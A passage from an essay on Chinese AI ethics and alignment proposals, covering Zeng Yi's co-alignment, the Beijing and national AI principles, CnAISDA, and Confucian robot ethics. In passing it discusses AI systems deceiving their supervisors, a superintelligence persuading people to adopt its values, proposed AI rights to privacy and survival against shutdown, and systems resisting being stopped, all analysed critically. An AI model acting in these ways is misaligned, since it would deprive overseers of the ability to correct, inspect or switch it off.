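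| Survival | Protect their own existence without endangering others, unless a legal ruling ends it | Not threaten AI as a group for human benefit, except against an extreme existential risk |

The rows on privacy and survival would make AI harder to control. People may have to look inside an AI to find out whether it is planning something dangerous, but this code lets them override its privacy only once it poses an actual threat. Switching off an AGI would be treated much like an execution and would require a court's decision. That would be right for a being that can suffer, but nobody has a reliable way to distinguish such a being from a machine that only appears to be one, in which case people would give up the ability to switch it off freely for no benefit.

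Zeng, Lu and Sun were optimistic because they expected superintelligence to surpass people in every cognitive ability, including empathy and altruism. That expectation is true only by definition. A machine that planned and persuaded better than anyone but cared about nobody would not meet their definition of superintelligence, yet it would be just as dangerous. They also warned that if people can't live in harmony with the animals and plants already on Earth, new and cleverer forms of life are less likely to live in harmony with people.

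Zeng has hopes for future machines but distrusts present ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*, he told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that current AI could not be trusted as a responsible agent in human decisions. He also warned that both near-term and long-term AI could pose a risk of extinction.

### Co-alignment

In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues develop symbiosis into a proposal for alignment. They argue that imposing human values on a superintelligence in one direction will fail. The methods then in use relied on people or weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, which could learn to deceive their supervisors or lose their motive for learning from them. The蓝 proposal combines empathy within the machine with external supervision. Automated tests would look for differences between the machine's values and people's, interpretable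 methods would locate the cause, and people would make the final decision.

People would also be expected to change. In what the group calls "super co-alignment", humans and superintelligence would together shape the values of their common society. There is a good case for letting values change. To use Zhu's example, a machine that had locked in the old rule against women remarrying would still be enforcing it. The paper refers to research on algorithms that track moral progress and try to predict it.

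But when both people and AI can change their values, agreement is no longer evidence of a good outcome. For example, if people start at 2 and the AI at 8 on a 0-to-10 scale of how much human freedom to give up for efficiency, the gap closes whether they meet at 2, 5 or 8. A superintelligence that persuaded everyone to accept 8 would be perfectly aligned by this measure. Human oversight offers limited protection, because the people making the final decision are the ones whose values have changed.

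Co-alignment therefore needs a test for whether people changed their minds for good reasons. One possible test is whether they would have approved of the change beforehand if they had known exactly how the AI would bring it about, though some real moral progress might fail that test too. In a later set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng observes that AI which can evolve by itself adapts easily, while human minds change much more slowly, and concludes that people face the harder task. This difference in speed is also a reason to let the AI do most of the adapting.

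## The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 and the national documents that followed

The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, which China's leading universities endorsed, included some of Zeng Yi's ideas. Their fifteen short paragraphs cover how people should develop, use and govern AI, and the last one names AGI and superintelligence as subjects for research. About three weeks later a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, with Zeng and Huang Tiejun among its members, issued eight national principles. The same committee published a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021. Over those two years the documents became vaguer about future machines and firmer about human control.

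### Who wrote and endorsed the Beijing principles

BAAI presented the principles on 25 May 2019. Many accounts, including one by TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, give the date as 28 May. BAAI seems to have put the text online that day, since *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020), a survey by researchers at three Chinese universities, dates the web version to 28 May.

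Zeng led the drafting and directed the research centre for AI ethics at BAAI, which organised the release. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, says that several kinds of stakeholders were consulted and that the science ministry gave its backing. TechNode thought the ministry had very likely approved the text, but inferred this from the ministry's support for BAAI. The State Council neither wrote nor endorsed the principles, and they had no legal force.

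Accounts differ on whether China's three big internet companies, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. TechNode lists them as endorsers, but Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) mentions them only as members of "an AI industrial league". The endorsement list published with the principles includes Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance, but no company. The list ends in "etc.", so it may be incomplete. Most likely, the alliance signed and some reporters credited its members. An alliance's signature is a weaker commitment than a company's because it doesn't commit any particular firm to changing a product.

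### Fifteen principles in three groups

| Group | Principle | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good | Progress for society and benefits for people and the environment |
| | For Humanity | Service to humanity and respect for human values |
| | Be Responsible | Concrete steps against ethical, legal and social harm |
| | Control Risks | Mature, robust, reliable and controllable systems |
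| | Be Ethical | Fairness, transparency, predictability and accountability |
| | Be Diverse and Inclusive | Benefits for as many people as possible, especially those whom developers easily neglect |
| | Open and Share | Open platforms, to avoid monopolies over data |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly | Users who understand a system well enough not to misuse it |
| | Informed-consent | People who know how AI affects their rights and can withdraw their data |
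| | Education and Training | Help in adapting psychologically, emotionally and technically |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment | Caution about applications with huge effects on jobs |
| | Harmony and Cooperation | Worldwide cooperation and no "malicious AI race" |
| | Adaptation and Moderation | Rules that keep up with AI without hindering its proper use |
| | Subdivision and Implementation | More detailed guidelines for particular fields |
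| | Long-term Planning | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence |

Nesta found that the Beijing AI Principles closely matched existing international principles. TechNode still thought the Beijing text had more substance than the principles released three days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's document consisted of five one-sentence principles and five one-sentence suggestions to governments.

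Zeng's Harmonious AI Principles of 2018 gave people duties towards AI, such as respecting its privacy. The Beijing list includes none of these duties, although Zeng was also its lead drafter. A university can endorse safer and fairer AI without taking a view on machine minds, but it would have found a machine's right to privacy much harder to endorse.

Two of the research principles can conflict. *Open and Share* encourages developers to spread the benefits of AI through open platforms, while *Control Risks* calls for them to keep systems controllable. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. This problem was already known, since OpenAI had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 over fears of misuse.

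### The four principles closest to alignment

*For Humanity* comes closest to stating the alignment problem. It says that AI research and development should "conform to human values as well as the overall interests of mankind." But this is a requirement on the research, and researchers with good values can still build a machine that pursues the wrong goal. For example, a well-meaning team might train a scheduling system to shorten a hospital's waiting list, and the system might do so by offering such inconvenient appointments that patients give up. Zhu Song-Chun had proposed a method for getting preferences into a machine, but the Beijing AI Principles don't specify one.

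The same principle forbids using AI "to against, utilize or harm human beings", which Xinhua renders more smoothly as "counter, use, or harm people". The word "use" covers cases where nobody intends harm, such as a video app that keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning to show more advertisements.

*Control Risks* is mainly about good engineering. Its goals are data security, the safety and security of the AI system itself, and the safety of its surroundings. For a delivery robot, this means that thieves can't read customers' addresses, hackers can't steer the robot, and it doesn't hit anyone.

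Of the four qualities the paragraph lists, only controllability helps directly when a machine and its operators have different goals. Robustness and reliability can make that situation worse, since a robust machine with the wrong goal is harder to stop than a fragile one. The Beijing AI Principles also call only for "continuous efforts" to improve, and do not specify how uncontrollable a system would have to be before its developers should keep it switched off.

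*Harmony and Cooperation* calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions "so as to avoid malicious AI race", guided by Zeng's idea of "optimizing symbiosis". But a race can be dangerous without malice. Two laboratories might each want to test a new model for six months but release it after two because each expects the other to do so. They would need a way to check each other's tests, and the principle doesn't include one. It also doesn't address the State Council's goal of world leadership in AI, which gave Chinese laboratories a strong reason to hurry.

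OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise was more specific than the *Harmony and Cooperation* principle, so outsiders could tell whether OpenAI had kept it, while nobody could tell whether a signatory had followed the principle.

The *Long-term Planning* principle set the document apart. It encourages continuous research on the risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence", together with "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. Zeng's 2018 comparison had found that most sets of principles did not discuss AGI or superintelligence. Universities and institutes central to Chinese science endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, which treated both as proper subjects for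 research.

This committed them to very little. The text does not specify who should do the research and provides no funding for it. The recommendation is also listed under governance rather than among the duties of researchers, although researchers would build the machine. And the text takes no position on whether superintelligence should be built, the question on which Zhou Zhihua and Huang had disagreed in 2018. Zhou could have endorsed research on its risks to show why nobody should build it, and Huang could have endorsed the same research as preparation for building it.

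### Eight national principles

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up its governance committee in early 2019. DigiChina lists seven members. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired it. The other members were Zeng, Huang, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, the political scientist Gao Qiqi, and two people from industry, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who had questioned Hawking in 2017, reportedly sent written recommendations for the first meeting.

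The committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and sought outside opinions before publishing its principles on 17 June 2019. The eight headings are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance, which means adjusting the rules as the technology develops. Zeng helped produce both the Chinese and English versions, according to the *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*.

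| Subject | Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | National Governance Principles (June 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Twelfth of fifteen, about cooperation between institutions and regions | First of eight, about humans and machines |
| Human values | Research and development should conform to them | AI development should conform to them |
| Control | Robustness, reliability and controllability, with auditing under another heading | All of these under one heading, plus resistance to tampering |
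| AI race | Avoid a "malicious" one | Not mentioned |
| Future AI | Research on augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | Research on "increasingly advanced AI" |

The national text moves harmony to first place and changes its meaning. The Beijing text calls for harmony among institutions and regions, while the national text calls for harmony between people and machines, which is closer to Zeng's own interest. However, the national paragraph then discusses human well-being and the misuse of AI without explaining what a machine would contribute to the harmony.

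Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the national text. The official English version on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences refers to a "higher level of AI in the future", in the last sentence of the last principle. The committee kept the task of studying future risks but dropped the two terms. Zeng and Huang, both members, had written about machines that surpass people, so not every member found the subject too speculative. The committee was writing for every company and agency in the country, and may have preferred a phrase that nobody would dispute. But the vaguer wording also makes the task easier to fulfil, because an official could take the phrase to mean next year's face recognition systems and fund research on those.

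The international paragraph also changed. The committee supported dialogue and a broad consensus, but "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", a reservation that the Beijing AI Principles did not include. This leaves every government free to keep its own standards, including standards that others consider dangerously low.

### The right to halt an AI system

On 25 September 2021 the committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which has 25 articles. It sets six basic requirements for everybody, then five norms for people who manage AI, four for developers, four for suppliers and five for users. The committee intended the norms to refine the 2019 principles. Most of the norms concern privacy, bias, fair competition and product quality.

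The fourth basic requirement, which contains the clauses on control, states that people must have full power to make their own decisions and the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and that they may leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. It also requires that AI always remain under human control.

Translations differ on whether the halt is permanent. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "terminate". A version from Zeng's institute, reproduced in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses "suspend", which is closer to the Chinese. The original verb, *zhongzhi* (中止), means to break off something that may resume later, while a different verb with the same pronunciation (终止) means to end it for good.

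Zeng's institute also translates the Chinese phrase for "human control" as "meaningful human control". The longer phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It sets a higher standard, since a person who approves a hundred machine decisions a minute is nominally in control but has no time to consider any of them.

The clause gives the right to "humans" without specifying which ones. A passenger should be able to stop a driverless train with an emergency brake, but if any passenger could halt the software that runs the whole network, one angry person could shut down a city's trains. Later articles suggest a more workable division, in which users could stop using the AI and people with the proper authority could stop the system. Under Article 16, suppliers must give users a simple way to leave the AI mode. Under Article 17, they must monitor their systems, guard against systemic failures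 and be ready to help the relevant parties intervene lawfully.

Like any off switch, this right is useless if the machine can prevent people from using it. Under Article 12, developers should "gradually" make systems verifiable, supervisable and predictable, which implies that systems are not yet so. No article covers systems that resist being stopped, and the document omits the 2019 sentence about more advanced AI.

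Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, treat the control clause as the first significant appearance of concern about catastrophic AI risk in Chinese policy. That reading is generous, because the clause appears alongside the right to refuse a service and could be invoked as readily by a bank customer who wants a human clerk as by someone who fears superintelligence. The committee had also referred to the risks of more advanced AI two years earlier. Still, "always under human control" is broad enough to cover AI that escapes human control, and officials worried about this can now cite a government document.

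The norms also moved away from Zeng's hopes for partnership. The first requirement promotes human-machine harmony but begins with the demand to be "people-centred", an approach Zeng had criticised as too narrow. The fifth always places final responsibility for an AI's actions on human beings.

### Children, technical work and enforcement

The *Subdivision and Implementation* principle had called for guidelines on particular fields, and BAAI produced guidelines for children in September 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for Children* is more concrete than the Beijing AI Principles. It says that children must be told, in terms they can understand, when they are talking to something that is not human. Explanations should fit the child's age, privacy protection should be much stricter than for adults, and developers should listen to children's opinions and set up a way to correct errors quickly.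 The document also calls for long-term studies of how AI affects children and severe punishment for people who use AI to violate children's rights.

This time companies endorsed the document under their own names, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the security software company 360, Megvii and the tutoring company TAL. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent are not on the list. The drafters still had no power to inspect a toy or a tutoring app, but a parent could at least check TAL's products against the document it had endorsed.

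Engineers took up some of the principles too. The 2020 survey of Chinese efforts describes projects on governance technology, and its references include work on federated learning, which lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Suppose one hospital trains on 300 patients and arrives at a value of 0.2 for some number in the model, while another trains on 100 patients and gets 0.6. They send these values to a central computer, which weights them by the number of patients:

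(300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.3

The hospitals repeat this for every number in the model, usually over many rounds, and no patient's record leaves its hospital. The method gives engineers a concrete way to protect privacy, although an attacker can sometimes learn about patients from the values the hospitals send. Other references cover pictures altered to fool a neural network, methods for proving that a network behaves correctly, and ways to measure fairness. Only one of the 42 references concerns AGI safety, and it came from DeepMind in London. References are only a rough guide to a field's work, but these suggest that few engineers were working on *Long-term Planning* by the end of 2019.

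Critics focused on the gap between the principles and how China used AI. TechNode accepted that the drafters were probably sincere but found the text hard to take seriously given the surveillance of ethnic minorities. In the same month that the principles were released, Alibaba brought its smart-city system to Shanghai with 1,100 facial recognition cameras. In October 2019 the US government put Megvii, Yin Qi's company, on an export blacklist, accusing it of involvement in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Megvii objected to the listing. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a paper from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, found that the gap between principles and practice was pronounced in China, though it existed elsewhere too.

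The national texts also lacked enforcement power. CSET pointed out that the 2021 norms include no enforcement mechanisms or punishments, and the OECD classes them as non-binding. Article 24 says companies and universities "may" write more detailed rules of their own, but does not require them to.

Zeng had answered part of this criticism when the committee presented its principles in June 2019. Liu reported that he said Beijing and Shanghai had become the first two pilot zones for AI innovation and that more concrete measures would follow there. A better reply is that other agencies were writing the enforceable rules. Carnegie Endowment (2022) distinguishes three approaches. The internet regulator made rules for online algorithms, focusing on public opinion. A government think tank developed tests and certificates for trustworthy AI. The science ministry, which oversaw the committee, worked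 on principles and on ethics review boards inside companies and institutes.

That answers the complaint that China had no binding AI rules, but it does little for alignment. The early rules dealt with recommendation algorithms and faked videos, and, as Singer and colleagues explain, their immediate purpose was to keep generated content within the party's limits. The ministry's approach has since become more procedural. CADE's *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence* describes a trial guideline from several departments for reviewing AI systems before and during their use. Reviewers are to consider human well-being, fairness and reliability.

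### From the ethics committee to an AI safety institute

Several of the same people later helped to create China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in November 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched on 11 February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. Its leaders include three of the seven members of the 2019 committee: Xue Lan, Zeng and Zhou Bowen, who had moved from JD.com to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The leaders also include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who speaks publicly for the association. BAAI is a founding member.

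Zeng had tried to establish a national AI safety body before CnAISDA was formed. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later took charge of Beijing-AISI, a safety institute under the capital's economy and information technology bureau. Other groups in Beijing and Shanghai were also bidding to become the national institute. The government avoided choosing between them by backing CnAISDA, a network of existing bodies. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for CnAISDA, whereas the British institute had begun with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

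Its founding document is much more direct about long-term risk than the norms of 2021. The signatories wanted the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and they mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that pose such risks, but the Chinese version proposes only early warning (*yujing*). A threshold is a level fixed in advance, such as a score on a test of whether a model can help to make a pathogen, so outsiders can see whether a developer has crossed it. Without one, somebody has to judge at the time whether a warning is needed.

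The tension between openness and control also came back. Fu argued at the time of the launch that open-source models are easier to misuse, but their openness helps people find problems. In March 2025, the US government added BAAI, which had released the 2019 appeal against an AI race, to its export blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid researchers to talk to each other, but it makes technical cooperation with BAAI riskier for Americans.

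Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, reported in its newsletter *Special Edition* that CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety in Shanghai that July. One panel was on "The Harmonious Future of AI and Humanity". CnAISDA also took up safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December.

In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (October 2025) judged that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action. They also noted that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was missing from the second round of commitments. A reader commented on the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other companies had already disclosed how they were carrying out the first. This weakens the point about DeepSeek but not the judgement on CnAISDA, which had mostly organised discussions.

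It was still doing so on 18 July 2026, when it brought more than 70 people from Britain, the United States, Singapore and other countries to a closed workshop on evaluating advanced AI and setting safety standards. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, both member institutions, presented safety benchmarks and a model for grading how well developers manage safety.

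Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that a new intergovernmental organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, was founded in Shanghai two days before the workshop, with 29 founding members including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA still described itself as China's representative in exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

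In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator, which has more power than either the committee or the association, had flagged loss of control as a risk.

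## Confucian and Daoist philosophers on intelligent machines

The national principles of 2019 promised harmony between people and machines but did not explain it. Scholars of Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought could say more about what it might involve. From late 2017 the Berggruen Institute brought them together with AI researchers in Beijing. Their essays appeared as a book, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, in Chinese in March 2020 and in English in 2021. Around the same time, philosophers and engineers at American universities proposed Confucian rules that a robot could follow.

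### The meetings and the book

According to the Berggruen Institute's announcement of the Chinese edition of *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the workshop organisers asked what human nature is, which ethics should govern relations between people and machines, and which human values, if any, a machine should learn. Sixteen scholars spoke at one of the workshops. The institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* reports worries about biased algorithms, cyberattacks and the dominance of great powers in AI. It treats as settled that AI could not yet threaten human existence, and the scientists present wanted work on digital ethics to come first.

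Seventeen people wrote for the Chinese edition. *Intelligence and wisdom* (Song, 2021), the English edition, has an introduction and nine chapters. Eight of the nine chapter authors had also written for the Chinese edition, according to the contents list in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book*. The English edition omits the chapters by Zeng Yi and Chen Xiaoping, so it is more purely philosophical. Several contributors worked outside China. Li Chenyang taught in Singapore, Stephen Angle at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, and Robin Wang in Los Angeles.

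### Song Bing on panic

Song Bing, who edited the book and directs the institute's China centre, thought there had been much less panic in China than in the West about existential risk from AI. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* gives three reasons, mainly that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put humans at the top of the universe. The *Book of Changes* places people between heaven and earth, in an order whose laws they must learn. Daoists hold that humans and the universe are one, and Buddhists hold that all sentient beings are equal. Daoist stories also have many immortals with greater powers than people, and a digital mind could be another such being.

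Her other reasons are that the *Book of Changes* teaches readers to expect constant change and that all three traditions teach people to examine and improve themselves first. On this view, people will not build morally sound AI until they behave better.

The Confucian scholar Peng Guoxiang made a similar argument in 2020, which Hou (2022) summarizes for Japanese readers in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("The current state of AI ethics research in China"). Peng thought the fear of conscious AI presupposes that people are the masters and machines their tools, an assumption that rules out friendship with a machine from the start.

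But a modest view of humanity's rank doesn't reduce any danger humans face. Song's essay also contains a simpler explanation for the calm, which is that many Chinese philosophers did not believe machine intelligence would ever exceed human intelligence. They therefore had no reason to panic about such machines, whatever they thought of humanity's rank.

Song also reports that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in industrialising China, and that many philosophers there wanted to guide and sometimes suppress AI because it is not a natural development. The same belief in unity with nature can therefore make philosophers calm or alarmed about AI. Surveys would be needed to show whether this belief had any effect outside philosophy departments.

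### Li Chenyang on the end of humanity

Li Chenyang's chapter plays on two meanings of "end", a stopping point and a purpose. In Li's view, humanity's claim to be special is coming to an end. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin traced people and other animals to a common origin, and Freud questioned how far reason governs human behaviour. Li sees intelligence as the last basis for the claim, which machines are now taking away.

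AI differs from the earlier blows to human uniqueness because engineers can try to copy any trait that someone says only humans have. The ancient Confucian Mencius thought people differ from animals in having a heart that cannot bear to see others suffer. Li replies that a medical robot can stop its work when it "perceives" suffering. Xunzi, a later Confucian, pointed to people's ability to form communities, and Li replies that military robots can coordinate too.

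Li thinks people should celebrate the loss. In the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, a disciple of Confucius meets a gardener who waters his plants from a jar, and recommends a machine that could irrigate a hundred plots a day. The gardener says he knows about such machines and would be ashamed to use one, because clever devices produce scheming minds. Li answers that the gardener is right to expect a loss but wrong to refuse, since simplicity was never the essence of being human. This argument is too quick, because people can value simplicity even if it isn't their essence. To justify refusing, the gardener only has to show that a simple life is better.

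Li offers two models of machine ethics. The Mencian model gives a machine an overriding principle against hurting anyone, which suits medical robots. The Xunzian model relies on rules that society makes, such as traffic laws, and a machine following it would pursue whatever goals it was assigned. Li combines the models in two principles: the primary goal of advanced AI must be to benefit humanity, and its other rules must be consistent with that goal.

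The Mencian model leaves out most of what Mencius meant. In his example, anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they hoped to win over the parents or impress the neighbours. Mencius cared about the motive, but a robot that stops when a sensor detects distress is following a rule, so Li's first model is a version of the second. The combined principles also put human benefit first, which is hard to reconcile with Song's account of traditions that do not give humans priority.

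### Where the contributors disagree

Li applied the Confucian doctrine of graded love to machines. Under this doctrine, people should feel affection for their family, care for people in general and carefully appreciate things. A hammer is a thing, but a robot that makes moral decisions might belong in the same group as people in general, so people could accept it as a moral being without treating it as an equal.

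Other Confucians drew the opposite lesson from the same doctrine. Song found them the most alarmed of the philosophers, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. If a machine bathes and feeds an old man, his son gains free time but loses the daily work that, in the Confucian view, teaches him to care for other people. In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence, Emotion, and Order* (2021), Gan Chunsong compares AI to the technologies of the Stone and Bronze Ages, because it changes how people produce things and so drives further technology in a self-reinforcing cycle.

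In the Chinese edition, Yao Zhongqiu welcomes machines as companions. The idea comes from Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian who wrote that all people are his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. Song (2025), in *Ideas for a Changing World*, credits Yao with the first analysis of AI in these terms and adds that AI is an "active" thing, which learns, remembers and makes decisions. That addition weakens the comparison, because the traditional duty not to waste or destroy things is safe to apply to a river but may not be safe to apply to something that makes its own decisions. Zhao Tingyang, by contrast, calls unlimited technological progress an uncertain gamble in his chapter.

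The Daoist chapters start from a different picture of intelligence. In *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?*, Wang (2021) applies ancient Daoism to technology that is already part of daily life. The *Zhuangzi* illustrates such flow with a well-known story about a cook who carves an ox by following the gaps between its joints, so that his knife is still sharp after nineteen years. A beginner could not do the same by following a list of cuts. In a 2025 lecture, Song uses Robin Wang's phrase "yinyang intelligence" for human intelligence, which tolerates ambiguity and changes course, and contrasts it with the "straight-line intelligence" of machines.

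Parts of that contrast were out of date when Song presented it. The lecture describes machines as confined to particular domains and poor at carrying knowledge from one to another, which was no longer true of the chatbots of 2025. The Daoist point is more useful as a warning about value loading, because a value that designers have fixed in words may stop fitting when circumstances change. But if a machine instead adapts to every situation, as the cook adapts to every ox, nobody can check in advance what it will do. In a later essay, *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (Wang, 2026), Robin Wang used a line from the *Daodejing*, "The bright Dao appears dim", to argue that true clarity does not dazzle, which is good advice for people who trust a chatbot because it writes fluently.

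### JeeLoo Liu's rules for robots

The most concrete proposal for loading Confucian values into a machine came from JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton. Liu presented it in English at a Hong Kong conference in 2017, and a Chinese journal published a translation in 2018. The first version had three rules, in order of priority:

| Virtue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Loyalty (*zhong*) | A robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role |
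| Reciprocity (*shu*) | It should not cause people the highest displeasure when it has other options |
| Humaneness (*ren*) | It must help people who seek moral improvement, unless that breaks the first two rules, and must refuse to help with immoral projects |

Liu reads *zhong* as loyalty to a role rather than to a person. Because AI might become extremely powerful, she wants each robot confined to one job and opposes building a "universal robot". Reciprocity comes from Confucius's advice not to impose on others what one would not wish for oneself. A robot has no wishes of its own, so Liu would give it a ranking of human preferences to consult. She leaves out filial piety, the devotion of children to parents, because a robot devoted to its designer could greatly endanger everyone else.

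Liu (2023), in *Confucian robotic ethics*, expanded the list to seven rules. Role still comes first and humaneness now comes last, with new rules on trustworthiness, flexibility, humility and respect between them.

Liu tested the rules on the trolley problem. Under these rules, a robot driving the runaway tram should divert it and kill one person instead of five, because minimising harm is part of the driver's job. A robot that is just passing by should do nothing. No robot, whatever its role, should push a man off a bridge to stop the tram. A driverless car should protect its passenger and never steer into a tree to save a school bus.

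She argued that this improves on Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The engineer Alan Winfield and colleagues had tested a similar rule on a real robot, using other robots to represent people about to fall into a hole. The robot reliably saved one "human", but when two were in danger, it hesitated in almost half the trials and both fell in.

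Giving a robot a role doesn't resolve that kind of paralysis. If two swimmers are drowning, a lifeguard robot has an equal duty to both, and loyalty to its role gives it no reason to save one before the other. An engineer could solve this with a rule to save the nearest person first, without drawing on Confucian ethics.

### A care robot and a relapse

An invented case shows how the original three rules work together. A care robot lives with a man who is recovering from alcohol dependence. One evening he starts drinking again and asks the robot to hide it from his daughter. Suppose the designers have scored people's displeasure from 0 to 10:

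| What the robot does | Who suffers most | Displeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Helps him hide the relapse from everyone | The father, who gets no treatment | 9 |
| Tells the daughter at once | The father, exposed against his will | 7 |
| Calls his nurse with his knowledge and leaves the daughter to him | The daughter, who finds out late | 5 |

Reciprocity rules out the first option. If the robot should minimize the worst displeasure, it chooses the third. Under the principle of humaneness, the robot should also support any effort by the father to stop drinking, and should not help him hide the bottles if that would encourage his worst habits.

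But loyalty comes before either of these, so the robot's job description determines what it should do. If a clinic has assigned the robot to nurse the father, confidentiality is probably part of the job and the third option stands. If the daughter has hired it to report any drinking, it must tell her at once, regardless of the displeasure scores.

The later rule on trustworthiness doesn't settle it either. Liu allows a robot to lie when a virtuous person would, so the robot has no absolute duty to answer truthfully if the daughter asks whether her father has been drinking. The father trusts the robot to keep a confidence and the daughter trusts it to tell the truth, but the rule doesn't specify whose trust comes first.

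Liu recognised that virtues conflict. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, she asked people to weigh loyalty against humaneness, and honesty against loyalty, in cases that included assisted suicide and lying by robots. A survey can show what the public would accept, but this approach is in some tension with her view that Confucian ethics is "elitist" and aims at people who are better than the crowd. In *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics*, Liu (2022) kept people involved in care robots' decisions, a sensible precaution when the rules leave so much undecided.

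### Robots that rebuke

Zhu Qin, Tom Williams and colleagues at the Colorado School of Mines wanted robots to object when people ask them to do something wrong. *Confucian robot ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) proposed a role-based approach as an alternative to the rule-based theories that dominated the field. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) combined this approach with experiments by team members.

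In those experiments, people read about or watched someone telling a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers. The robot asked only which one the person meant, but the question implied that destroying a computer was acceptable. Afterwards, participants believed more strongly that the robot would see nothing wrong with the act, and they thought the act more permissible themselves.

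A robot can therefore weaken a moral norm without giving any opinion. Other teams had found that it can also strengthen one. People often gave up what they had planned when a humanoid robot refused a command or showed distress. Williams and colleagues had also found that people liked robots more, and thought their replies more appropriate, when the severity of the reply matched that of the offence.

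Zhu and Williams's Confucian argument is about what a rebuke does for the person who receives it. Confucius expected good friends to be demanding and distrusted people with "a clever tongue". A friend who sees someone doing wrong should say so, even if it is impolite. Zhu and Williams argue by analogy that a robot teammate should care about its human colleagues' character as well as their compliance, citing Liu's rule of humaneness.

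This bears on whether AI can lead people to genuine virtue, the question Angle took up in *Intelligence and Wisdom*. The experiments measured opinions and immediate behaviour. A man who spares the computer because a robot objected may have become more considerate, or he may damage it once the robot has left the room. Researchers could distinguish these only by observing people for longer, including when no robot was present. Wen, Kim and colleagues, a group that includes Zhu and Williams, later pointed out that a robot may also affect how people behave towards others who never meet it. This would increase both the possible benefit and the damage from a robot that rebukes people for the wrong things.

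The effect of a rebuke also depends on how people respond to shame. Elder (2023) notes in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* that much English-language philosophy and psychology treats shame as largely destructive, while Confucian philosophy and many East Asian communities connect it with moral growth. A friend's criticism also carries weight because it puts the friendship at risk, whereas a robot has no friendship to lose. The person a robot rebukes may also attribute the criticism solely to the company that sold it.

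### Who assigns the role?

Liu, Zhu and Williams worked in the United States and wrote for an international audience in robot ethics, so their proposals are weak evidence of what scholars in China thought. The Chinese responses are better evidence, and the two that Hou describes, both from 2020, were critical.

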